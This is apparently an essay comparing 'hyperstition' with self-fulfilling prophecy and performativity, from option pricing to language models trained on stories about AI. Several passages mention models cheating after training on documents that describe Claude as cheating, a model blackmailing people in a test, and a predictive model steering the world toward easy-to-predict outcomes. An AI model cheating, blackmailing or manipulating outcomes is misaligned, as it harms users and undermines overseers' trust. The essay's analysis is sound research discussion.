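Suppose a candidate in a two-way race would get 48% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to back a strong contender, so she gains a quarter of a point for every point by which a published forecast exceeds 40%. If a pollster publishes 48%, she gets 48 + 0.25 × 8 = 50%, and the forecast is wrong. If the pollster publishes 50.67%, she gets 48 + 0.25 × 10.67 = 50.67%, and the forecast is right. That number is called a fixed point, because putting it into the formula gives the same number back. She also wins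 an election she would otherwise have lost, so the forecast of her victory is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense.

The 1954 results assume that a slightly different forecast changes people's reactions, and therefore the outcome, only slightly. Without that assumption, there may be no correct forecast to publish. For example, suppose an app can only report a road as clear or jammed, and all drivers believe it. If it reports a clear road, they all take it and cause a jam, but if it reports a jam, they stay away and the road is clear.

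A situation can also have several fixed points. A bank can survive because everyone expects it to and leaves their money in, or fail because everyone expects it to fail and takes their money out. A rumour can move the bank from one outcome to the other, but it can't produce just any outcome. A rumour that the bank's gold had turned to lead might cause a run, but it wouldn't change the gold. Hyperstitions have the same limit, so belief could help to build cyberspace but couldn't raise Lemuria from the sea.

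The forecaster might also be a language model. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, asked what would happen if people acted on the predictions of a future model that was very good at predicting the world. In their example, users ask what a stock's price will be in a year and trade on the answer. If the model predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. They might all prefer a rise, but anyone who hears that the price will fall is still better off selling.

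Training wouldn't settle which prediction such a model should make, because its predictions never affect its training data. It wouldn't be rewarded for taking its influence into account or for ignoring it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that it might search for predictions that make themselves true, and that the search would favor futures that are easy to predict. Since dead people are easier to predict than living ones, those usually aren't good futures.

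Hubinger and colleagues consider one remedy in which users let a random number decide whether anyone reads the prediction, and ask the model what would happen if nobody read it. But other AI systems might guess what the model would have predicted, and people might act on those guesses. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think users would probably have to ask only about imagined worlds that contain no powerful AI.

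This is only a worry about a possible model. There is better evidence that people will fulfil a machine's predictions about them. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) reports an experiment in which people learned how an algorithm had scored them, and their behaviour moved towards the score even though the score was badly wrong. Merton's "self-fulfilling prophecy" easily covers this case, with a machine in place of the person who started the rumour.

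### The training loop in numbers

The loop from stories to models and back to stories has fixed points too. Let *r* be the share of AI stories in a training corpus that are hostile, meaning that the AI in them is an enemy. Let *h* be the hostile share among stories that people write, and let *s* be the fraction of the AI stories in each new corpus that models wrote. Finally, let *k* measure how far models exaggerate what they read. If *k* is 1, they write hostile stories exactly as often as they read them, and if *k* is 1.5, they write them half as often again. Then

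next *r* = (1 − *s*)*h* + *s* × *k* × *r*

Suppose that a fifth of the stories people write are hostile (*h* = 0.2) and that models write half of each new corpus (*s* = 0.5). If *k* is 1 and *r* starts at 0.2, the next value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so *r* stays the same. If a fashion for killer robots raises *r* to 0.6 for one round, *r* then falls to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25 on its way back to 0.2, because the models repeat the fashion but people's ordinary writing dilutes it each time.

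If *k* is 1.5, *r* rises from 0.2 to 0.25, then to about 0.29 and 0.32, and eventually settles at 0.4. To find the resting point, set the next *r* equal to the present one, which gives

*r* = (1 − *s*)*h* / (1 − *s* × *k*)

This is 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4, so the hostile share of the corpus ends up twice that of human writing, although people have not changed what they write. The share *r* cannot rise above 0.6, because people still write half of the stories and only a fifth of theirs are hostile. It reaches that limit once *k* is about 1.67, when every AI story that the models write ends up hostile.

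Returning AI text to the training corpus does not make a story spread unless models also amplify it, though people sometimes write as if it did. If models only repeat what they read, the hostile share returns to its level in human writing. The amount of model-written text also matters. If it makes up only 5% of the stories, a *k* of 1.5 raises the resting point from 0.2 to about 0.205, which hardly anyone would notice.

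The same arithmetic applies to people who want to add kind stories. The effect of a single batch of novels, like that of the fashion for killer robots, fades unless someone keeps adding more. A lasting change in what people write works better. With *k* at 1.5, cutting *h* from 0.2 to 0.15 lowers the resting point from 0.4 to 0.3, so the loop doubles the improvement.

This model leaves out a lot. Real corpora keep old text, which slows any change, and developers filter what they collect. Nobody knows the value of *k*, and it could easily be below 1 for assistants trained to be pleasant. The variable *r* counts stories rather than misdeeds, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that even a large rise in *r* might not change behaviour much, since documents about misaligned AI did little harm in realistic tests.

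### Fiction and sincere prediction

Although a prophecy is supposed to be about the real future, self-fulfilling prophecies often start as fictions, so a fictional origin doesn't clearly distinguish hyperstitions from them. In Boston in 1920, Charles Ponzi promised investors a 50% profit in 45 days from trading postal coupons between countries. He never tried to carry out this plan and paid early investors with money from later ones. Their profits persuaded others to invest, and for some months the total invested each month was four times the previous month's. Biggs counts the belief that the scheme paid high returns as a self-fulfilling prophecy for as long as it lasted, because the investors didn't know that their own money was making it true.

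Unlike Ponzi, William Gibson wasn't lying, and nobody who read about cyberspace in a novel had to believe that it existed. The belief that mattered came later, when investors expected networks to make money. If that sincere expectation helped create a profitable industry, Merton's concept covers that part of the process. It doesn't cover the earlier step, in which a novel gives an engineer something to build, because the engineer has a plan rather than a false belief about the present.

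"Hyperstition" covers that step, so it is the broader word here. But if it covers every idea that someone carries out, then architects' drawings and shopping lists are hyperstitions too. The definition needs another condition to exclude them. The obvious one is that the fiction must attract people who had no intention of carrying it out, but that brings the word close to Merton's "self-fulfilling prophecy" again.

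Biggs raises a doubt about Merton's main example, and the same doubt applies to cyberspace. White Americans may have denied Black children good schools out of hatred and fear, and adopted the belief that these children were less intelligent to justify doing so. In that case, changing the belief would have changed nothing, and the process would not have been a self-fulfilling prophecy. Similarly, companies that were going to build networks anyway may have borrowed the language of cyberspace to sell them.

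### Circulation without belief

A hyperstition is also supposed to work without being believed, as long as it circulates. The CCRU saw this as a strength and called it "unbelief". Buyers of the Goatseus Maximus coin seem to be a good example, since they only had to expect that others would buy it too.

But that expectation is itself a belief. "The price will go up" is a prediction, and the buyers made it true by acting on it. Merton's bank works the same way. A depositor who knows the bank is sound but expects her neighbours to panic should still hurry to withdraw her money. Even someone who thinks the rumour is probably false may decide to go, because a wasted trip to the bank is much less bad than losing one's savings. So a run can happen even when very few people believe the bank is in trouble.

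Biggs's stricter version does exclude some of these cases. Drivers in Britain keep left because they expect others to, and they know that this is the reason. Since nobody misunderstands anything, Biggs calls this a self-enforcing convention, not a self-fulfilling prophecy. A coin whose buyers all know that its price depends only on other buyers would also count as a convention. So Goatseus Maximus differs from a prophecy as Biggs defines it, but "convention" already describes most of that difference.

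Research on placebos suggests that disbelief weakens at least some effects. In ordinary drug trials, patients know that they may be getting a dummy treatment, and the dummy reduces their pain by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary). In experiments that tell patients they are receiving an effective painkiller, the reduction is about 0.85 standard deviations, roughly three times as much. The two kinds of study may differ in other ways, but the gap makes it hard to believe that a fiction works just as well on people who know it is fiction.

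### Prophecy on purpose

The depositors at the Last National didn't intend to ruin it, whereas the CCRU and the makers of Hyperstition AI's novels set out to bring something about. Merton described self-fulfilling prophecies as something that happens to a society, and was more interested in stopping them than in starting them. His model for stopping them was deposit insurance. An average of 2,276 American banks a year suspended operations around the crash of 1929, compared with 28 a year in the twelve years after the government introduced insurance and other banking laws. Merton thought that insurance worked because it removed the reason to panic, and he expected much less from campaigns to educate people out of their false beliefs.

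Other people, including Ponzi and some psychologists, have started self-fulfilling prophecies deliberately, and sociologists have never needed another name for the result. In the 1960s, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson picked schoolchildren at random and told their teachers that these children had unusual potential. Across later experiments with IQ tests, about 63% of the children picked this way scored above the midpoint of the others under the most favourable conditions. Experiments with trainees in the Israeli army found a larger effect.

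Trying to produce a self-fulfilling prophecy is a distinct activity, even though the process is the same as when nobody intends it. English has no ordinary word for this activity except unflattering ones such as "hype" and "propaganda", and "hyperstition", as Land defines it, can fill that gap. If someone writes 5,000 novels about kind machines in the hope of making machines kinder, "self-fulfilling prophecy" describes the effort only if it succeeds.

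The psychologists had an advantage over most people who practise hyperstition because they could lie. Their experiments depended on teachers not knowing that the names were random, and Biggs suspects that teachers in later studies grew wary when researchers arrived with lists of gifted children. A movement that publishes its plan to make a fiction real gives its audience the same reason to be wary.

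### When nobody believes the story

Merton thought that self-fulfilling prophecies occur only in human affairs. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, for example, doesn't change its orbit. Popper at first took a similar view, but later noticed that even in molecular biology, expectations often help bring about what people expect. Language models are even less like the comet, because training on a description of AI can change the AI being described.

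This process has no obvious believer. A novelist who invents a treacherous computer knows that it isn't real, and perhaps nobody at the AI company reads the novel before training a model on it. If the model later behaves a little more like the fictional computer, nobody will have predicted it.

People have already extended the older concept partly in this direction. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (2023) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy, roughly, as a prediction that brings about its own truth. The definition doesn't mention belief. In *Making a Murderer*, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen discuss software that rates a defendant as likely to reoffend. If the defendant goes to prison and the experience leads to further crime, the rating comes true, whether or not the defendant believed it. But the rating is still a prediction about that person. A novel about a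 computer needn't predict anything about the model that learns from it, and the people who train the model don't act on what the novel says.

We could treat the model itself as the believer. Biggs describes pupils who accept a teacher's low opinion of them and so study less. Hu and colleagues used documents that described Claude as a model that cheats, and these fit the pattern reasonably well. A model trained on them may predict that Claude will cheat, and then cheat when it is playing Claude. For this to happen, the model only has to give some continuations a higher probability than others. It doesn't have to hold beliefs in the human sense.

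Even so, the model differs from the pupil in an important way, because it makes no separate decision to act on its prediction. When a base model plays an AI character, predicting what the character will say and saying it are the same operation. A depositor who expects the bank to fail still has to decide to withdraw their money, and a pupil who expects to fail can decide to study anyway. The closest human case is the placebo, where expecting pain relief brings relief without the patient having to do anything.

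This is the best case for a new word, but it owes little to the CCRU, which invented the word, because the CCRU's examples all worked through people. Its phrase "element of effective culture that makes itself real" was an evasive way to describe cyberspace, since thousands of people built cyberspace. The phrase is a fairly good description of a text that changes a model without anyone intending it to.

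Merton's account is still useful as a warning against treating a fulfilled prediction as proof that the predictor was right. Suppose a researcher publishes a warning that AI systems will blackmail people, and a later model does so in a test. The researcher may have been right about AI in general, or the warning and others like it may have taught the model what to do. The test result looks the same in both cases. Mertens, King and colleagues similarly argue that self-fulfilling prophecies in medical prediction prevent doctors from telling their successes from their failures. Nobody can rerun the failure of Merton's Last National Bank without the rumor, but AI researchers can train a second model without the warnings. Tice and colleagues did something close to this.

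### Counting the failures

A critic could accept all this and still think that the word does more harm than good. It has associations with time travel and Lovecraft's gods that a researcher has to explain away, and "text about AI affects AI" is short enough to use instead. The word may also encourage bad habits with evidence. People call stories that come true hyperstitions but have no special name for the others and forget them, which makes it easy to compile an impressive list that includes cyberspace, Bitcoin and Goatseus Maximus.

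An old swindle shows how misleading such a list can be. A con artist writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a stock will rise and half that it will fall. Each week after that, the con artist writes only to those whose last forecast was correct, and splits them the same way. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct forecasts in a row and is ready to pay for the eleventh. Someone who hears only about fictions that became real is in much the same position.

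"Self-fulfilling prophecy" is also a name for successes, so it doesn't prevent this mistake either. But sociologists, psychologists and economists have spent decades checking how often such prophecies occur, with some disappointing results. Besides the findings about banks, they found that teachers' expectations are mostly accurate, and that the effects of wrong ones seem to fade over the years. Biggs stresses that most false beliefs do not make themselves true. Neither Land nor the CCRU checked hyperstitions in a comparable way.

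Merton was more relaxed about failures and wrote that a single success proves that something can be done. That is true, but one success doesn't show how often attempts succeed.

An experiment with music suggests how hyperstition in the investment sense might be better tested. Researchers set up a website where people could download songs and see how popular each one was. Partway through, they secretly reversed the ranking, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. The false ranking had a large effect, and people began to download songs that earlier visitors had ignored. Over time, though, the best songs climbed back up. The researchers could separate the effect of a song's reputation from the effect of its quality because they knew how popular it had been before they reversed the ranking. Cyberspace had a good story and also turned out to be useful, but nobody has a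 similar record for separating the effects of the two.

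## Does hyperstition say more than "performativity"?

"Performativity" has an advantage over "self-fulfilling prophecy" as a description of what happens to language models, because it doesn't require anyone to believe anything. The philosopher J. L. Austin, who seems to have coined the word "performative", explained it in a 1956 BBC radio talk that MacKenzie and Bamford describe in *Counterperformativity*. Philosophers had concentrated on sentences that report facts and are either true or false. Austin pointed out that someone who says "I do" at a wedding is taking part in a marriage rather than reporting on one.

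### Promises, verdicts and stories

Saying "I promise to pay you 100 euros tomorrow" is enough to make a promise. Likewise, when the foreman of a jury says "guilty", the defendant becomes a convicted criminal, even if he did nothing wrong. Both depend on conventions about who can say what, and when. *Do Economists Make Markets?* (MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu, 2007) repeats Austin's example of a shipyard worker who tries to name a new ship the *Mr Stalin* but fails because he has no authority to name ships.

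Austin soon noticed that ordinary statements do things too. Telling someone that the door is open, for example, may be a reminder or a warning. He therefore distinguished what people do *in* saying something from what they bring about *by* saying it. If I say that I will shoot you, I threaten you in saying it and may alarm you by saying it. The threat is complete once you have understood me, but the alarm depends on how you react.

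A hyperstition works like the alarm. William Gibson didn't create a computer network by writing the word "cyberspace". If his novels helped, they did so through engineers and investors who could have ignored them. A story about AI changes a language model only if a company collects it, it passes the filters and the training program adjusts the weights.

Because of this difference, Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects to sociologists who apply Austin's word to economic theories. Saying "I promise" is promising, whereas a theory affects an economy through a long chain of causes. An economy may also come to resemble a theory only a little, unlike a promise of 100 euros, which is a complete promise of that exact amount. Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, replies that Austin counted the effects of speech among the things people do with words, so the broader use is legitimate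 if writers make clear which sense they mean.

Ortmann calls a claim or theory "reflexively performative" if spreading it affects what it describes and so makes it more or less accurate. This is close to the definition of a hyperstition, but it also covers claims that become false because they spread.

### How economics shapes markets

The French sociologist Michel Callon applied Austin's word to economics in 1998. He wrote that economics "performs, shapes and formats the economy, rather than observing how it functions". By "economics" he meant accounting and marketing as well as academic theory. One example is the "Chicago Boys", Chilean economists trained at or by the University of Chicago, who set out to rebuild Chile's economy on free-market lines under General Pinochet.

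Callon's claim is so broad that it is hard to test. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, divided it into grades. Performativity is *generic* if people in the economy use some piece of economics, such as a theory or formula, and *effective* if that use affects the economy. It is *Barnesian*, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if the use makes the economy more like the theory, and *counterperformativity* is when the use makes the economy less like the theory.

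It is harder than it looks to show that performativity is effective and not just generic. American officials used game theory when they auctioned parts of the radio spectrum, but the critics Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah suggested in effect that the auctions would have turned out much the same without it.

MacKenzie chose these terms over "self-fulfilling prophecy" partly because "prophecy" suggests a belief. A formula built into software or an office routine can change prices even if its users doubt it or don't know it exists. A novel in a training corpus can likewise influence a language model even if the model's users doubt the story or don't know it exists.

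### The formula that came to fit

MacKenzie's main case is option pricing. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before a certain date. If the share rises above the strike price, the owner can buy it at that price and sell it for more. Otherwise, the owner loses only what the option cost.

In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, which Robert C. Merton had helped to put on a firmer basis. They reasoned that a trader could copy an option's payoff by continually adjusting a holding of shares and cash. An option should therefore cost the same as the copy, or traders could make a riskless profit from the difference. For the simplest kind of call option, the price is

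C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

where

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

*S* is the share's current price, *K* is the strike price, *T* is the time left in years and *r* is the interest rate on a safe loan. N(*d*) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is below *d*. The remaining input, σ, is the share's volatility, a measure of how much its price moves in a year. Traders can look up the other inputs, but they have to estimate future volatility.

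For a one-year option to buy a $100 share for $100, with an interest rate of zero, the formula gives a price of $7.97 if volatility is 20% and $11.92 if it is 30%. Traders can also run the formula backwards. If this option sells for $11.92, its "implied volatility" is 30%.

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on 26 April 1973. Mathew Gladstein, a trader who had hired Scholes and Merton to supply prices from the formula, found call options selling for 30–40% more than those prices. He phoned Scholes and said, "Your model is a joke." Scholes checked with Merton and insisted the formula was right, so Gladstein asked his firm for more money to sell the overpriced options.

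People like Gladstein pushed prices down by selling. Rivals who thought the formula's prices were too low still had to match them or lose customers. Black sold printed sheets of prices at $300 a month for 100 shares, and traders rolled them up and carried them onto the crowded trading floor. The sheets came with instructions for "spreading", which meant finding two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one.

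According to the formula, all options on one share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. The economist Mark Rubinstein tested this with Chicago prices from August 1976 to August 1978 and found typical deviations of about 2%. For options on whole stock indexes, which were introduced in the 1980s, the deviations were about 1%. Spreading tends to remove the differences Rubinstein was measuring, so people who used the formula probably helped to make prices fit it.

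The 40% and 2% figures measure different things, though, so they don't show that the error fell. Gladstein compared prices with an outside estimate of volatility, while Rubinstein checked whether prices agreed with one another. Rubinstein worked out volatility from the option prices, so if every option had been too expensive, the test would mostly have recorded a higher volatility. In the example above, a price 40% too high looks just like a correct price for a share with a volatility of 28%.

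Traders' use of the formula can't explain everything either. Trading became cheaper after 1975, when the New York Stock Exchange abolished fixed commissions, which brought the market closer to the formula's assumption that trading costs nothing. The new exchange also replaced private deals through brokers with open competition, just as the formula appeared. Mixon (2009) concluded that the exchanges directly caused the growth in trading, while the formula was secondary and refined methods that traders already had. In South Africa, according to research that MacKenzie and colleagues cite, options sold to ordinary investors were still as badly priced as they had been in the early twentieth century, so publishing a formula evidently isn't enough unless traders compete to use it.

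### What changed in 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%, and futures contracts on the broader S&P 500 index fell by 29%. Under the bell-curve assumptions behind the formula, the fall in the futures had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. "Portfolio insurance", a strategy based on the formula, may have made the fall worse. Large investors had bought it to limit their losses, and it worked by selling more as prices fell. That day, a trader for one of the firms providing it told his bosses that making all the required sales would drive prices to zero.

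After the crash, options on the same index with different strike prices no longer had nearly equal implied volatilities, and the old pattern has not returned. If portfolio insurance deepened the crash, people who used the formula helped make it stop fitting market prices, which would be counterperformativity. But nobody has been able to determine how much of the fall portfolio insurance caused.

The change does help MacKenzie answer one objection, that the formula was simply correct and traders gradually learned to price options properly. If so, the fit should have lasted. But traders may have learned in 1987 that crashes are more likely than the formula assumes, without the formula having caused anything. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) reaches a suitably limited conclusion, that option theory "did not make itself wholly or permanently true".

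The banking crisis of 2007–08 is a clearer case of counterperformativity. Credit-rating agencies published the models they used to rate bundles of loans, so bankers could search for the highest-paying bundle that would still get a good rating. Loans that pay more are usually riskier, so the bankers were in effect searching for the riskiest bundle that would pass. Default rates on securities backed by risky mortgages turned out to be around a hundred times what one agency had assumed. The assumptions had been defensible given past experience, but publishing the models gave bankers a way to make those assumptions false.

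### Can a language model have a looping effect?

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a related process, the looping effect. Experts place people in a category, the people change in response, and the experts then have to revise the category. Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread, patients learned which symptoms doctors expected and began to show them, and doctors changed their account of the disorder to match.

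A language model trained on descriptions of language models resembles this in some ways. Training on documents saying that Claude cheats made some models cheat more, and later models can learn from what people write about each model that companies release. But Hacking's patients could know about the diagnosis and embrace or resent it. A base model cannot consider a description before training adjusts its weights, and once training ends, new descriptions affect only its successors.

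Dogs may be a closer parallel to language models than patients are. Ortmann cites an argument by the philosopher Khalidi that people's ideas of tame and wild wolves affected how wolves evolved and helped to produce a new species, though the wolves didn't have to understand those ideas. Training on descriptions of AI counts as a looping effect if domestication does. Under a stricter definition, which requires someone who can respond to the label, the nearest case is a model that responds to a description of itself in its prompt, and that response usually ends with the conversation.

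### Performative prediction

Most machine learning theory assumes that a model's predictions don't change the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped this assumption, because people who react to a prediction can change the data used to test it.

Let θ stand for a model's parameters (its weights), *z* for one example in the data, and ℓ(*z*; θ) for the penalty the model receives on that example. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from releasing the model. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if

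θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θ*)

Here E means the average, and "argmin" means the value of θ that makes the average smallest. In words, if developers release the model, let the world react, collect new data and retrain, they get the same model back. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest average penalty on the data that its own release produces. To find one, developers would have to account for the different data each candidate would produce.

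Suppose a lender predicts that each borrower will default with probability *p*, and charges more interest when *p* is higher. The extra interest pushes some borrowers into default, so the default rate is 0.1 + 0.8*p*. The penalty for a wrong prediction is the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. If the lender starts with *p* = 0.2, the default rate is 0.26. Retraining moves *p* to 0.26, then to about 0.31 and 0.35, and eventually to 0.5, where the prediction matches the default rate.

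That stable prediction is the worst one the lender could make. Half the borrowers default, and the average penalty is 0.25. If the lender had predicted 0, only 10% would have defaulted, and the penalty would have been 0.1. Predicting 1 would have made 90% default, with the same penalty of 0.1. A lender who cared only about accuracy would therefore have no reason to prefer predicting 0 to predicting 1, even though predicting 1 causes far more defaults.

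Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which retraining leads to a stable model with nearly the lowest possible penalty. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) showed that with stronger feedback, retraining can lead to the worst model instead, as in the lending example. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023), distinguishes learning, in which a model gets better at predicting people, from steering, in which its predictions change what people do. It also discusses "performative power", a measure of how far a platform can steer its users.

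More recent work has made stability look both more common and less reassuring. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that keep learning from new data converges to stability, including any method whose average penalty gets close to that of the best single model in hindsight. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape events and still make predictions that no practical test can tell from the truth, then discusses whether such predictors are worth having.

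For a language model, D(θ) would include the text that the model and its users produce after its release. The resting point in the earlier arithmetic about hostile AI stories was stable in a similar way, so a training loop can settle without becoming harmless. But the theory is about what happens after a model is released. It treats a novel published decades earlier as part of the data and doesn't specifically explain where the novel came from.

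### Hyperstition in MacKenzie's grades

MacKenzie's grades concern economics, but they also work for other texts if we replace "a piece of economics" with "a text" and allow training programs to count as users. The table applies the grades to the three AI senses of hyperstition and to the millennium bug.

| Case | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace (investment sense) | Generic, perhaps effective | Investors and engineers used the idea, but nobody knows what they would have done without it |
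| Goatseus Maximus coin (investment sense) | Effective, partly Barnesian | The posts helped to make one coin valuable, which is much less than they prophesied |
| Documents about well-behaved AI (training sense) | Barnesian | Models trained on them gave far fewer misaligned answers, even after post-training |
| Documents about misaligned AI throughout training (training sense) | Barnesian at first, then counterperformative | Misaligned answers were above the figure for web text before post-training and below it afterwards |
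| Role-play as Maitreya (prompt sense) | Barnesian within one conversation | The model took on the character, but its weights stayed the same |
| Warnings about the millennium bug | Effective, perhaps counterperformative | Firms spent a great deal, and the repairs may have prevented the failures |

The documents about misaligned AI in Tice and colleagues' experiment show why a name for the opposite result is useful. Someone looking only for hyperstitions might have stopped at the base model and reported a success.

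The millennium bug shows why it helps to separate effective from Barnesian performativity. The CCRU treated the panic as proof that the story had made itself real. On MacKenzie's scale, the spending that followed shows only that the warnings had an effect. The warnings would be Barnesian only if they had made computer failures more likely.

The prompt sense comes closest to Austin. When children agree that a broom is a horse, saying so is enough to make it one in their game. Telling a model that it is Maitreya sets up a similar game, but what the model then writes is an effect of the prompt, and the model may play the part badly or refuse.

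### What does hyperstition add?

Performativity doesn't require anyone to assert that a text is true, so "hyperstition" isn't the only concept that can cover fiction. Economists usually want their theories to be true, but the ones MacKenzie describes tolerated false assumptions. Milton Friedman argued that important theories have "wildly inaccurate" assumptions and that economists should judge a theory by its predictions. The option formula assumed that trading cost nothing, which everyone knew was false. Ortmann adds that people can spread a claim without vouching for it, as lecturers do when they teach a standard model and Black did when he sold price sheets.

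A better argument for "hyperstition" is that it picks out fictions that no institution backs. Economic theories have the support of professors, journals and government advisers, while a novel or a joke about a cryptocurrency has to spread without them. A blog post on The Society Pages that discusses the novelist Margaret Atwood calls hyperstition a valuable concept and argues that a piece's form affects how believable readers find it. Atwood's *The Year of the Flood* is published as fiction, but she writes in the acknowledgements that many of its details are "alarmingly close to fact".

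The contrast with economics is weaker than it seems, because the option formula also started with little support. Its inventors were young, options drew little attention, and a leading journal was reluctant to publish the paper. Chicago's floor traders were not in awe of professors, but the formula was public and fairly easy to use. Stories about AI reach language models through some of the largest companies in the world. Still, the defenders have a point about what researchers notice. Someone studying authoritative theories might never think to examine fan fiction, but a training program will also learn from it if developers leave it in the corpus.

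The claim about time is the part of hyperstition that performativity lacks altogether. Perdomo and colleagues come closest to it when they describe stable predictions as accurate about "the future outcomes that manifest from acting on the prediction". But the prediction still comes before the outcome, so the mathematics doesn't support the CCRU's stronger claim.

Deliberate practice doesn't neatly separate hyperstition from performativity. The Chicago Boys wanted to change Chile, and the essay *The Sword, the Sponge and the Paradox of Performativity* argues that scholars who write about the future nearly always hope to influence it. A stranger case is the Options Clearing Corporation, which guarantees options traded on American exchanges and uses a mathematical model to set the deposits it demands from traders. A model based on the bell curve treats a huge price movement as almost impossible,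 so when one happens, the estimate of risk jumps and the corporation suddenly demands much more money, which can make a crisis worse.

The corporation therefore switched to a model in which extreme movements are fairly likely. With this model, the corporation's demands change less after a shock, which makes a spiral of losses less likely. MacKenzie and Bamford call this "deliberate counterperformativity", because the corporation assumed a dangerous world in the hope of avoiding it. People who publish warnings about AI hope for something similar. The term "hyperstition" doesn't fit such cases, since its definition covers only fictions that help to bring about what they describe.

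The strongest reason to prefer "performativity" is that some researchers who use the term have traced causes. MacKenzie followed the option formula from a journal to Black's sheets, then to particular trades, and then to prices, and still called the result a conjecture. Researchers also have a name for cases in which a theory undermines itself. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), an article on the Chicago exchange, acknowledges that performativity has limits and needs to be combined with older ideas in sociology, such as how traders act together as a community.

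Others have used "performativity" less carefully. Callon once wrote that "all science is performative", to which Ortmann objects that astronomers do not create planets by publishing theories about them. Santos and Rodrigues (2009) concluded that the research so far had failed to support Callon's thesis. Ortmann lists half a dozen things that scholars have meant by "performativity", which can therefore be as loose a term as "hyperstition".

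Someone could use the word "hyperstition" and still trace causes the way MacKenzie does. For a story about AI, the equivalent of Black's sheets would be a record of which documents entered a training corpus, how often the training program used them, and how the model behaved without them. Researchers who train their own models have such records, but for most commercial models only the companies have them.
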